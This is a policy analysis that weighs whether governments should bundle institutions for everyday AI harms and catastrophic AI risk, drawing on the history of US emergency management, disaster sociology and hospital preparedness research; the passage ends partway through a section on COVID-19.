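# Should one set of institutions handle both everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk? The shared-capacity argument

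## The argument and the terms it needs

Supporters of the shared-capacity argument hold that a government should build one set of institutions to deal with both the harm AI already does to people, such as discrimination and fraud, and the chance that AI will cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. They borrow the reasoning from emergency management, where many researchers and officials favour one general system to prepare for floods, fires, epidemics and attacks over a separate system for each.

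The argument matters most when there is only one budget. Suppose a government already pays for an office that hears complaints about hiring software. When a rejected applicant complains that the software marks down people of her age, an investigator asks the employer and the software company for records and tests whether she is right. Ministers now also want someone to watch for AI-enabled mass harm, such as a group using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. They can give the complaints office the new task, along with more staff and wider powers, or spend the same money on a separate body. The office's staff already know how to take in reports, get documents from companies and test software, but they have probably never handled secret intelligence or had to reach a decision overnight. The choice depends on whether their experience matters more than these gaps, and people who study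 disasters have argued over a version of that question for decades.

### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

An everyday AI harm is a harm that AI already does to people or groups in ordinary use. For example, a biased hiring tool harms particular people each time an employer runs it, and a court or regulator can put at least some of that harm right afterwards. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm so large that the normal means of coping fail. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several possible catastrophes, including AI that speeds up the production of biological weapons, a financial meltdown that starts with AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons that starts with AI in military command systems.

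CNAS grades crises by who has to respond. An emergency requires local crisis management, and a disaster requires regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and at first the state either cannot manage it or manages it badly. The top grade, existential risk, would overwhelm every state and end in the collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. In this report, "catastrophic AI risk" covers the top two grades, since the normal means of coping fail in both. Under this scheme, a crisis's grade depends partly on preparation. The same release of a pathogen could be a disaster in a country with spare hospital beds and a catastrophe in a country without them, so a dispute about capacity is also a dispute about how many events become catastrophes.

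Some harms fit neither definition well. CNAS warns that AI tools can degrade the information the public relies on, and so weaken a state's ability to cope with a crisis that has some other cause. For example, residents of a region might grow used to AI-generated fake alerts, each a nuisance that few people would file a complaint over. If a dam then began to fail, residents might ignore a real evacuation order and die. Until then, investigators looking for individual victims would find too little to act on, and analysts looking for mass casualties would find none.

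### Where the all-hazards idea comes from

The U.S. Code treats emergency management as the government function of coordinating everything a country needs to prepare for disasters, protect against them and respond. Emergency managers divide this work into four phases, which also appear in the U.S. Code's *Authority and responsibilities* section on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Mitigation reduces long-term risk, for example by keeping houses off a flood plain. Preparedness means planning and training, response means saving lives during the disaster, and recovery means rebuilding.

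In the United States much of this grew out of preparation for nuclear war. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, describes the Federal Civil Defense Administration's "Duck and Cover" messages and the media campaigns about fallout shelters. By the time Richard Nixon became president in 1969, public and government interest in civil defence had fallen far below its early-1960s peak, according to *The History of Emergency Management*, a short account on the website of the town of Newfields, New Hampshire. A memorandum from Nixon's National Security Council then recommended a "dual-use" approach, in which the same programmes would prepare citizens for war and natural disaster, and proposed replacing the Office of Civil Defense with a Defense Civil Preparedness Agency.

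That new agency paid for the work that gave the field its present shape. The National Governors' Association contracted with it to write six reports on emergency management in the states, on subjects from disaster mitigation to domestic terrorism. The best known is *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a guide for governors that FEMA's *Emergency Management References* dates to May of that year. Its second chapter covers what comprehensive emergency management is, a sign that the term was still new to governors.

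FEMA dates from the same period and was founded in 1979. The Town of Newfields credits an executive order that President Carter issued on 20 July 1979, partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that spring. But the National Governors' Association had already written about "the new" agency in its terrorism report of December 1978, before the accident. On 16 May 1979, *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities*, a statement by congressional auditors, also called FEMA new and described a planned order that would merge three existing agencies into it, including the civil defence agency. The July order therefore looks like the point at which the older agencies merged into a body the government had already decided to create, and Three Mile Island can at most have sped up the process.

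"All-hazards" later became the name of the planning method. Domestic Preparedness recounts that in September 1996 FEMA issued a guide to all-hazards emergency operations planning for states and localities, which drew on Hurricane Andrew and the Midwest floods of 1993. Officials added an annex on terrorism after the Oklahoma City bombing. The web page for a successor to that guide, FEMA's *A Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning*, traces some of its material to the Federal Civil Defense Guide of the 1960s. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress wrote the approach into law. Under the U.S. Code, the head of FEMA must build both the "common capabilities" that all disasters require and the "unique capabilities" needed for the types of incident that pose the greatest risk to the nation. This report similarly defines an all-hazards approach as planning built on the functions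 that most emergencies require, with additions for particular hazards.

This history gives the argument about AI limited support, for two reasons. First, the legal version of the all-hazards approach already makes an exception for the gravest risks, so anyone who cites it in favour of sharing has to explain why catastrophic AI risk does not fall under that exception. Second, American officials began by preparing for nuclear war, and the states later adapted those preparations to storms and floods. Proposals for AI usually go the other way, starting with institutions that handle weekly complaints and extending them to a catastrophe that may never happen. Being able to adapt plans for a catastrophe to smaller emergencies does not show that the reverse is possible.

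### The argument in four premises

A function is a task required in an emergency or in oversight, such as warning, coordination or investigation. Capacity is the people, tools, legal powers and practice that allow someone to perform a function. Shared capacity is capacity that serves more than one kind or scale of harm. Bundling means giving one institution, law or coalition responsibility for both everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk.

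1. Most functions are the same for everyday AI harms and for AI catastrophes.
2. Capacity that a government builds on everyday harms carries over to catastrophes.
3. Building the capacity once saves money and wins wider political support.
4. Joining the tasks does not crowd out the rarer one.

The conclusion is that governments should bundle their AI institutions.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 needs its own argument. Premise 1 concerns which tasks there are, while premise 2 concerns carry-over, or how far capacity built on ordinary events still works in extreme ones. Even when the function stays the same, a skill practised in ordinary events can make things worse in an extreme one. On an ordinary night, an ambulance crew does well to get its patient to hospital as fast as it can. In an accident with very many casualties, the same habit overloads the emergency rooms, as the American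 sociologist Quarantelli (1994) pointed out in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*. Crews should instead sort the injured and spread them across the hospitals in the area.

Premise 1 has respectable support in disaster research, and Quarantelli wanted generic planning with one main coordinating organisation for all kinds of disaster. However, he compared events like a chemical spill and an earthquake, or a cyclone and radioactive fallout, which differ in cause but are all disasters for a community. A biased hiring tool and an engineered pandemic also differ in size, by many orders of magnitude. Supporters of bundling therefore need a broader claim than the all-hazards literature set out to establish.

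Premise 3 makes one claim about money and another about politics, and either could be true without the other. Quarantelli made both claims about disaster planning. He said that a generic approach takes less time, money and staff, and avoids duplication and gaps. He also said that it lets planners mobilise a wider range of groups, which creates a more powerful constituency. He listed these advantages without giving figures.

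Crowding out, the subject of premise 4, happens when one task loses effort because another task in the same institution takes the staff or attention. In the complaints office, applicants write in every week and expect an answer, while the team that watches for mass harm may go years without a case. A manager with a backlog would think that team has people to spare.

The four premises don't have to hold in every case. If three-quarters of the functions overlap and a little crowding out occurs, bundling may still be the better choice, so the size of each effect matters more than its existence. There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. CNAS observes that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers the US government already treats as national-security priorities, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse. If sharing is a good idea, a government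 could have the people who watch for AI-assisted bioweapons share capacity with the people who watch for other bioweapons. Supporters of bundling have to show that the office for hiring complaints is a better partner than a public-health laboratory, and the fact that hiring complaints and bioweapons can both involve AI is not enough.

### The distinct-capacity view

The opposing position, the distinct-capacity view, is that dealing with catastrophes takes capacities that institutions do not build by working on ordinary harms. Its defenders deny premise 2, on carry-over, and premise 4, on crowding out. They can grant much of premise 1, since someone has to give warnings and investigate causes in both cases. They can even grant that a joint office would cost less, but argue that the savings would come from doing less.

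Neither camp can easily cite Quarantelli in its support, because he favoured generic planning but rejected scaling up from small events. In a national study of the American chemical industry, his research centre found many officials who thought they could prepare for toxic releases and explosions simply by extending everyday health and safety measures. He called such views "simply wrong" because a disaster differs from an accident in kind, and he added that catastrophes differ from disasters just as much. Together, his positions suggest sharing capacity across hazards of similar size and being cautious about sharing it across sizes.

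Civil defence provides a precedent for the case against premise 4. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* argues that from the 1950s onwards state governors and emergency managers were far more interested in natural disasters than in nuclear war, and drew civil defence resources towards disaster preparation until the programmes became "dual use". On this account, preparing for the frequent hazard took resources from preparing for the rare one. However, the same facts can support premise 3. Interest in civil defence had already collapsed by 1969, and without floods and storms to justify the spending, there might have been less of it for any purpose. Nobody can observe what a programme devoted only to nuclear war would have received in the 1970s, so the precedent shows that resources can drift towards the frequent hazard, but not whether preparation for the rare one ended up worse off.

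A joint agency can also drift toward the rarer task and neglect the everyday one. *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil Defense for the Homeland Security Era* (2014) reports criticism that present-day homeland security puts terrorism first and neglects fires and floods. Premise 4 protects only the rarer task, so a person who works on discrimination could accept it and still expect a joint agency to abandon hiring complaints as soon as a frightening new model appears.

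CNA describes a pattern that may explain both complaints. American emergency management concentrated on terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, on regional planning for large natural disasters after the 2005 hurricanes, and on public health during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. If attention follows the most recent shock, a catastrophe that has not yet happened is unlikely to get much of it.

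### Coalition, institution, function

Arguments about bundling often go wrong because people mean different things by it. A government or a movement can combine issues in one coalition, one institution or a single function, and American history includes an example of each without the others.

A coalition is a set of groups that press for the same law or funding. Around 1978, civil defence officials and state governors were already working together on a programme that covered both terrorism and disaster mitigation, while the federal duties were still split among three agencies. In AI policy, civil-rights organisations and researchers who fear engineered pandemics could likewise back one bill that sets up two regulators.

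Merging institutions does not guarantee that their staff will work together. After the three agencies became FEMA, it still supported state planning through separate programmes, each for one type of disaster or one phase of preparedness. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Consolidation of Federal Assistance Resources Will Enhance the Federal-State Emergency Management Effort* that this separation sometimes perpetuated a "fragmented piecemeal approach". A single AI agency could repeat the pattern if its discrimination and catastrophe divisions shared no information.

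Functions can also be joined across institutions. Under the U.S. Code, the head of FEMA sets standards for the Nuclear Incident Response Team, a specialist federal unit, and runs joint exercises with it, whether or not the team is part of FEMA's parent department. The specialists keep their own skills and organization while training with others. The AI equivalent might be one laboratory that tests hiring software for a labour regulator and advanced models for a security agency.

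These arrangements depend on different parts of the argument. A coalition needs only the political half of premise 3, and its members can disagree about everything else. A shared laboratory needs premises 1 and 2 to hold for testing, and it could succeed even if nothing learned from hiring complaints helps anyone warn the public of an attack. A merged agency relies on all four premises, and on premise 4 most heavily, because one director with one budget decides each year which task loses staff.

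## Which functions are common to most hazards

The idea that most emergencies call for the same functions came from fieldwork. In the seven years before 1972, sociologists at the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, studied more than 100 community disasters in the United States. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, the "dual-use" successor to the Office of Civil Defense, paid them to write up their findings for planners.

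### Tasks from the hazard and tasks from the response

In that report, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972), in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, divided the work of a disaster into two sets of demands. Agent-generated demands are tasks that the hazard itself creates, the "agent" being whatever does the damage, such as a hurricane or an explosion. They listed eight:

- warning, which includes detecting the hazard and getting people to take it seriously
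- preparation before impact, such as sandbagging or evacuation
- search and rescue
- care of the injured and the dead
- food, clothing and shelter for survivors and relief workers
- restoring essential services such as power, water and telephones
- protection against continuing threats, such as fires that break out afterwards
- community order, particularly directing traffic near the scene

Response-generated demands are tasks that arise from the effort to cope with a disaster. The five demands are communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and control and authority. Suppose a chemical plant explodes and fire crews arrive from four towns. Their radios work on different frequencies, and nobody has an up-to-date list of the buildings already searched. Nobody has called the owner of a crane that could lift the rubble. Two crews search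 the same street while no one searches the next, and it is unclear who has the authority to move one of them. These problems come from the rescue rather than the explosion, and the same crews would face them after an earthquake.

The second list gives premise 1 its best support, because its five response-generated demands arise wherever many organisations have to act together quickly. The agent-generated demands depend more on the hazard, since an explosion allows little warning and a pandemic needs no search and rescue. Dynes and colleagues thought that the response was often as much a source of problems as the disaster's impact.

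However, they also observed that in normal times a community's organisations can work largely independently, so overall coordination hardly matters. This is a problem for the shared-capacity argument about AI. When a rejected job applicant complains about hiring software, one investigator writes to one employer and one software company. The case creates almost none of the five demands. An office could handle thousands of such complaints and get little practice in the functions that disasters most clearly share.

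Dynes and colleagues wrote about natural disasters and set aside riots and nuclear war. They told planners not to dwell on scenarios with 10,000 casualties, because a single major disaster in the United States was very unlikely to kill more than 100 people. They expected some of their findings to apply to other emergencies, to the extent that those emergencies had elements in common with natural disasters, but had not tested this.

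### Why the type of hazard matters less than its timing and reach

By 1994 Quarantelli could draw on about four decades of disaster research to support his case for generic planning. His main example was warnings. He wrote that the same kinds of message and warning system get people to evacuate whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout, and that the same things make people doubt the warnings.

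He applied this when the US National Weather Service invited him to a meeting about why citizens paid too little attention to its warnings. He replied that the Service should instead ask why it did not issue warnings that people could take seriously. Its messages were technically correct but full of jargon, and it later changed some of the wording. His advice is not specific to weather, so it could also have helped a chemical regulator whose warnings had the same problem.

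Quarantelli found similar patterns in medical care and rescue across many types of disaster. The less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, some hospitals are underused, and survivors do most of the early search and rescue. Planners can prepare for these patterns without knowing which type of disaster will occur.

He thought the important differences between disasters were in predictability, controllability, speed of onset, length of forewarning, duration, scope of impact and destructive potential. Earthquakes and explosions have different physical causes, but most of them give no time to evacuate, so they pose a similar planning problem. Chemicals can explode, burn, suffocate or pollute, so one plan for "chemical disasters" would have to cover events with little in common. A single hazard can also combine long forewarning with rapid onset. In an example from Dynes and colleagues,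 a tsunami may give a town hours to evacuate but strike too fast for it to improvise once the wave arrives.

On this basis, Quarantelli called for one main coordinating organisation. Its general plan could still include special provisions where a hazard needs them, such as instructions for decontaminating an area after a radiation leak. He expected generic planning to bring lower costs, fewer gaps, a stronger political position, and a more efficient and effective response.

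Quarantelli proposed a coordinating body but rejected the military model of central control, because organisations in a disaster have their own lines of authority and need to make many decisions at the same time. For AI regulation, his argument supports an office that makes a labour regulator, a financial regulator and a security agency plan together, but it doesn't show that the three should become one agency.

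### One plan in three layers

The fullest practical version of this thinking is FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the third version of Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101 (CPG 101), which tells state and local officials how to write an emergency plan. FEMA does not require one format, but the one it considers probably the most common has three layers. A base plan sets out who is in charge and how the jurisdiction's emergency system works. Functional annexes each cover one task, such as communications, sheltering or damage assessment. Hazard-specific annexes cover whatever is specific to one threat, without repeating the functional annexes.

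FEMA justifies the format with the example of evacuation. Floods, wildfires and releases of hazardous material differ in how fast they develop and how large an area they affect, but any of them may lead a town to order an evacuation and open shelters. It therefore makes sense to work out once how to run a shelter.

A pandemic shows how the layers interact. Suppose a town's hospital is running short of nurses and ventilators. The base plan sets out who activates the emergency operations centre and who can ask for outside help. The functional annex on mutual aid explains how to get staff and equipment from neighbouring towns. But the pandemic annex may warn that the neighbours need everything they have, so an official who read only the functional annex could waste time calling towns that had nothing to send. The pandemic annex also covers work that a flood does not normally require, such as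 expanding hospital capacity for a long period, coordinating vaccinations and dealing with limits on movement.

In the guide, FEMA gives pandemics a separate annex from other biological incidents because they spread more widely and last longer. But it considers the response to a terrorist attack essentially the same as the response to a comparable accident, apart from law-enforcement matters such as finding out who was responsible. Both choices follow Quarantelli's rule, since FEMA separates events that differ in reach and duration and groups events that differ only in cause.

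All-hazards planning has always allowed for arrangements specific to one hazard. FEMA describes 19 example annexes for particular hazards, from drought to the accidental release of chemical weapons. It notes that state and federal laws impose special planning requirements for some hazards, and that jurisdictions in the federal programmes for radiological emergencies and chemical-weapons stockpiles must meet extra rules. A town may keep a separate plan for one hazard, as long as the main plan refers to it and explains how the two fit together. Someone who wants special arrangements for catastrophic AI risk can accept all of this. They disagree with supporters of shared institutions about how much belongs in the special annex and whether the functional annexes would still work.

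### What the hospital evidence can show

If hazards share common functions, an organisation that is ready for one emergency should tend to be ready for others. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, tested this on 24 general hospitals in Israel, covering mass-casualty events, toxic or chemical events, and biological events such as pandemics.

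They scored the hospitals on 490 measures drawn from earlier research and a panel of 229 experts, keeping only items that more than 60% of the panel agreed on. Of these, 239 applied to all three kinds of emergency, 67 only to mass casualties, 78 only to toxic events and 106 only to biological ones. The measures included whether an emergency department had at least 15 protective masks immediately to hand and whether 70% of its staff had trained for toxic events. Sixteen evaluators from the health ministry and the Home Front Command, the Israeli military's civil-defence arm, read each hospital's written procedures and then visited. About 30 doctors and nurses in each hospital also answered 56 standard questions.

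Hospitals that did well on one type of emergency tended to do well on the others. Adini and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.55 between mass-casualty and toxic events, 0.54 between mass-casualty and biological events, and 0.46 between toxic and biological events. Squaring these figures shows that a hospital's rank on one type of emergency accounts for only a fifth to a third of the variation in its rank on another.

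The more useful result is about which components of preparedness carry over from one type of emergency to another. The table gives the correlation between a hospital's score on each component and its overall readiness for each type of emergency. A dash means that Adini and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation.

| Component | Readiness for mass casualties | Readiness for toxic events | Readiness for biological events |
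|---|---|---|---|
| Training and drills for mass casualties | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Training and drills for toxic events | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Training and drills for biological events | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Equipment for mass casualties | – | – | – |
| Equipment for toxic events | – | 0.75 | – |
| Equipment for biological events | 0.51 | – | 0.59 |

The high correlations between a component and readiness for the same emergency are partly automatic, because the drill score is part of the overall score. Correlations across different emergencies are more informative. Drills for any one type of emergency correlated with readiness for every type, while equipment mostly did not, which Adini and colleagues attribute to the special gear that toxic and biological events need. Results for written procedures were mixed. Procedures for mass casualties had no significant relationship with readiness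 for mass casualties, possibly because experienced staff no longer rely on the document.

There are several reasons not to lean on these numbers too heavily:

- Adini and colleagues acknowledge that strong leadership could explain the pattern. A good director may prepare a hospital for everything, in which case drills for one emergency need not help with another.
- They do not say whether the 239 common measures counted towards all three scores. If they did, the scores would correlate to some extent by construction.
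- Israel had already told all its hospitals to build their plans on a common base, so there was no group of hospitals with separate plans to compare them with.
- The study left out radiological events, for which only seven referral hospitals have a special doctrine. It therefore says little about hazards that a country assigns to a few specialist centres.

Most importantly, the study measured preparedness but not whether hospitals with higher scores saved more patients. Marcozzi and Lurie (2012) made this point in *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary in the same journal. Both worked on preparedness at the US Department of Health and Human Services, where Lurie was the assistant secretary in charge. They said the science of preparedness was in its infancy and that it was hard to link preparations to lower rates of illness and death. They also wanted a much shorter set of validated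 measures, since few countries could track 490.

Even so, Marcozzi and Lurie welcomed the study as support for the all-hazards approach and took it to mean that preparing for one kind of disaster helps with others. The correlations don't establish that, and their department was already moving its guidance toward the all-hazards approach. Other evidence was scarce at the time. Bayntun (2012), in *A health system approach to all-hazards disaster management*, reviewed 143 documents published between 2000 and 2011 and found none that evaluated a disaster approach covering a whole health system.

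The hospital study offers modest support for premise 1. It suggests that drills and organisation are more widely useful than specialised equipment, at least among emergencies that send large numbers of patients to the same hospital. An AI regulator might also find that its exercises help with many kinds of incident while its testing tools help with only one, but a study of 24 hospitals is not enough evidence to infer that.

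### Ranking the hazards instead

Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020), in *Top hazards approach*, think all-hazards planning has promised too much. They argue that it artificially lumps together very different scenarios and often fails to prepare the public well. They propose ranking hazards by local indicators of risk, then giving the top ones priority and planning for each separately. They say this keeps the cost advantage of all-hazards planning and prepares people better.

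This argument has some merit, because a common plan can become an excuse for vagueness, and a family on an earthquake fault needs to know what to do in an earthquake. But ranking hazards can also fail, because the next disaster may not be near the top of the list, or may arrive together with another. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how disaster agencies in India, Japan and the Philippines had planned around single hazards. When people had to evacuate during the pandemic, the evacuation centres ran short of tents, masks and isolation rooms. The researchers thought that planning for several hazards together would have worked better.

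A second reply is that planners can rank hazards and still share functions across them. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000*, for example, urges hospitals to prepare above all for extreme temperatures, floods and storms, but also to be able to adapt quickly to other kinds of disaster. Planners can use the ranking to decide which drills come first, and rely on the common functions when the ranking is wrong.

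For AI, the results would depend heavily on how officials ranked the risks. If they counted past incidents, fraud and discrimination would come first and an AI-assisted pathogen would not appear. If they multiplied probability by the number of possible deaths, the pathogen might come first, based on an estimate that nobody can check. Bodas and colleagues use local risk indicators, which are easier to find for river floods than for events without precedent. Their approach therefore supports separating the largest risks from the others, as the distinct-capacity view proposes, but it doesn't identify which AI risks are the largest.

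### The 2025 order against all-hazards planning

The dispute entered federal policy on 18 March 2025 with Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. In it, President Trump told his national security adviser to review preparedness policies and recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". For critical infrastructure, such as food supplies, he wanted a shift to a "risk-informed approach". He also asked for a National Risk Register to quantify natural and malicious threats.

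In another clause, the President complained that the federal government organised preparedness through overlapping and overbroad "functions", named six such schemes, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. He objected to their complexity and to poor communication with states and citizens. Someone could share those objections and still think that floods and fires call for the same shelters.

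The contrast between all-hazards and risk-informed planning is also weaker than the order suggests. In the opening paragraph of its 2021 guide, FEMA had already described its method as "risk-informed" and said it aimed to help officials write all-hazards plans. It told jurisdictions to assess their risks before deciding which capabilities to build. The White House may have meant the order to move money and attention towards the gravest threats, which would put it close to the top-hazards approach. But the order contains no evidence that common functions had failed.

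Much of the debate that followed was about who pays for disasters. The President's FEMA Review Council, whose findings were supposed to inform the preparedness review, reported in May 2026, about six months after the order's deadline for that review. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* reports that the council wanted to replace FEMA with a leaner agency and give states more responsibility. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports that it also proposed raising the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%. Some of the changes would probably need congressional approval.

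According to former FEMA head David Richardson, the administration had dropped the idea of abolishing the agency by September (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). That autumn, in an opinion article titled *Last Chance*, Richardson described a leaked FEMA memorandum on winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. He approved of the aim but predicted that the plan would fail because officials were too afraid of bad headlines to cut staff. He is a partisan witness, having tried to shrink the agency himself.

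None of this settles whether hazards share functions. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so FEMA is still legally required to build both common and unique capabilities unless Congress changes the law. The part of the episode most relevant to AI is the council's complaint, summarised by CBS News, that FEMA had taken on so many missions, including vaccination, that it had drifted from its core role. That is an argument against giving one agency too many jobs, and it could be right even if every job used the same skills.

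### Sorting AI harms by how they unfold

Quarantelli warned against treating "chemical" as a useful category for planning, and "AI" has the same problem. The word covers both software that marks down older job applicants and a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The table below classifies five AI harms on four of his dimensions. The entries are rough, and another case of the same harm could be classified differently.

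| Harm | Speed of onset | Forewarning | Controllability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Slow, one applicant at a time | Long, if someone tests it before use | High: the employer can switch it off | Scattered applicants |
| Faulty update to benefits software | One day | Little, unless testing catches it | High: the agency can reverse it | Every claimant on the system |
| Wave of fraud with cloned voices | Days | Some, after the first reports | Low: the offenders are hard to reach | Many households in many places |
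| Market crash that starts with AI trading | Minutes | Little or none | Partial: exchanges can halt trading | A national economy or more |
| Release of an AI-assisted pathogen | Days to weeks | Some, after the first cases | Low once it spreads | Possibly every country |

By subject, the first three hazards are everyday harms and the last two are potential catastrophes, but they group differently by how they unfold. The faulty update and the market crash both happen suddenly, and someone can intervene at the source of each. In both cases, the institution must be able to stop a system quickly, which takes a person on duty with the legal power to act before the investigation is complete. A benefits agency that has practised suspending its software overnight has learned something that a market regulator also needs to know.

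The fraud wave and the pathogen also both begin with scattered reports that look unrelated, and nobody can switch either one off. Officials have to spot the pattern early and tell the public what to do. If Quarantelli is right that warnings work in much the same way across hazards, people who write fraud alerts and people who write health alerts could learn a lot from each other.

The biased hiring tool is the exception. Its harm unfolds slowly and rarely calls for a public warning, and an investigator can take weeks without making it much worse. This is a problem for supporters of bundling, because discrimination complaints are one of their standard examples of everyday harm. On these dimensions, a fraud unit or a team that handles software failures would be a better partner for catastrophe planners.

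But Quarantelli's list also includes scope and destructive potential, and the pairs differ on both. A household that ignores a fraud alert may lose its savings, but people who never saw a health alert may die if their city ignores it. A fraud office could send a thousand good warnings without ever having to persuade a whole city to stay at home.

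## How catastrophes differ from disasters

Differences in size are the hardest test for premise 2, the claim that capacity built on everyday harms carries over to catastrophes. Quarantelli wanted one general plan for every type of disaster, but he did not think that skill in handling small events prepared anyone for large ones. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* (2006), an essay written for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina, he argued that the work itself changes between an emergency and a disaster, and again between a disaster and a catastrophe.

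### From emergency to disaster

In an emergency, local services can cope by following their usual procedures. Savitt and Montano (2026), in *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, a chapter on how to classify COVID-19, give the example of a large car pile-up in Chicago in 2020. Their example of a disaster is the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, which took more organisations and more complex plans to manage. Quarantelli listed four changes that organisations face when they move from one to the other:

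- They have to deal with many more organisations, most of them unfamiliar. At a large plant fire in Canada that affected only one community, a researcher counted 348 organisations on the site, including 31 fire departments and 27 federal bodies.
- They lose some of their independence. A body that doesn't exist in normal times may give them orders, and they may have to accept the destruction of property, for instance to make a firebreak.
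- They have to work to different standards, for example by giving each injured person less individual care.
- Public agencies take over private goods, equipment and buildings, often without the normal legal procedure.

He thought hardly any researcher would still dispute this first jump. Emergency managers took longer to accept it, and early fieldworkers sometimes heard them describe a disaster as just a "very large scale traffic accident".

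The first jump already causes trouble for an AI regulator, even without a catastrophe. Suppose a faulty update to benefits software stops payments to two million people one morning. An office that handles hiring complaints is used to hearing each case carefully and giving the company time to reply. If it did that here, families would go without food while they waited. The office would do better to restart everyone's payments and correct individual errors later, while working with banks, charities and local councils that it has never dealt with. This is still an everyday AI harm, but an office that is very good at handling hiring complaints could handle it badly.

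### From disaster to catastrophe

Quarantelli then listed six ways a catastrophe differs from a disaster. He illustrated them mainly with Hurricane Andrew, which hit southern Florida in 1992, and with Katrina.

| In a catastrophe | In a disaster | Andrew or Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Most buildings suffer heavy damage, including the bases of the emergency services | Damage affects parts of the community, and most emergency bases survive | Andrew destroyed or seriously damaged many police, fire, welfare and medical buildings. Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans |
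| Local officials cannot do their usual work, sometimes well into the recovery | Few officials lose the ability to work, and only briefly | After Andrew, many social workers and their clients had no way to reach each other |
| Nearby communities cannot help | Help pours in from outside towards one place | After Katrina, the small cities of southern Mississippi got no help from the area's main city |
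| Most everyday activities stop at the same time | Life goes on almost normally a few districts away | Andrew destroyed or badly damaged more than half the homes in southern Dade County, along with much else |
| National media cover the event for longer and check stories less | Outside media usually lose interest within days | During Katrina more rumours spread, and coverage made looting look typical when most people were helping each other |
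| National politics takes over | A symbolic visit by leaders is often enough | After Katrina, FEMA's weak position inside the Department of Homeland Security became a major problem |

The second and third differences undermine an ordinary emergency plan the most. A town's plan assumes that its own officials will run the response and that neighbouring towns will send people and equipment. In a catastrophe, both assumptions can fail on the same day. Outsiders then have to take over many leadership roles, which causes friction with the local people still working. Neighbouring towns may also need the same generators and doctors, and so compete for help instead of supplying it as they normally would.

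Catastrophes differ from disasters more in how organisations behave than in how individuals do. In both, Quarantelli wrote, people seldom panic, households mostly evacuate together and neighbours help each other. But in a catastrophe, organisations take longer to assess the situation, pass on worse information and find it much harder to coordinate. He doubted that the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for running an emergency response, suited disasters, and thought it even less suitable for catastrophes.

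Quarantelli's list is an expert's generalisation from a small number of cases. He was writing before the systematic studies of Katrina had appeared, and he described parts of his account as educated guesses. He also classed the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the Tangshan earthquake in China as catastrophes, so the list isn't limited to hurricanes, but he didn't measure how often each difference occurs.

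One of Quarantelli's examples also supports the shared-capacity argument. According to anecdotal reports, only about two-thirds of New Orleans police officers reported for duty and stayed. Quarantelli noticed that nobody said the same of the fire department, and suggested that the police might have had organisational problems. If he was right, some of what looks like an effect of the catastrophe came from an ordinary weakness that better management could have fixed beforehand. An institution's everyday quality would then matter in a catastrophe, even if it isn't enough.

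### Similar types or similar sizes

Quarantelli wrote that the principles for planning and managing major disasters "are not necessarily invalid for catastrophes", and gave two that probably still apply. Crisis plans should stay as close as possible to everyday ways of doing things, because people respond better when they don't have to act in unfamiliar ways. Planning should also start from the ground up, which he considered even more important in a catastrophe than in a disaster. He added that catastrophes call for much more improvisation.

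Supporters of shared AI institutions can use the first principle. If familiar routines work best, an official who phones an AI company in a crisis benefits from having phoned it many times before and knowing who will answer. An office that asks companies for records every week builds these contacts, while a specialist unit that waits for a catastrophe may not. This advantage is limited, because Quarantelli advised keeping familiar routines where they still work, and his six differences describe conditions in which many of them don't.

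The larger problem for premise 2 is that most of the evidence for common functions comes from comparing different types of hazard of similar size, as the Israeli hospital study did. Adini and colleagues explain that the hospitals set up similar admitting sites for every type of emergency and, as far as possible, send staff to the same site each time. They change only the parts specific to the hazard, such as isolation or decontamination. This system is sensible for a hospital that is open, has staff and can take patients, but we can learn little from it about a region where most hospitals have closed.

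To justify having the same institutions handle both everyday and catastrophic AI harms, a government would have to show that people who deal with thousands of small harms will also perform well when one enormous harm occurs.

Quarantelli doubted this, but his doubts don't refute premise 2. A good test would compare places with strong everyday services to places with weak ones after the same kind of catastrophe. Hurricanes rarely allow this comparison because they hit one region at a time, but COVID-19 hit every region.

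### What COVID-19 showed

The pandemic split disaster researchers. Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, argued that it disproved, or at least undermined, many parts of all-hazards planning. They named early warning, the medical and public health response, reliance on international help, the choice of lead agency, and the way the crisis became political. They called a pandemic a unique disaster that needs an entirely different way of planning, and again proposed the top-hazards approach, which uses separate plans for the highest-ranked hazards.

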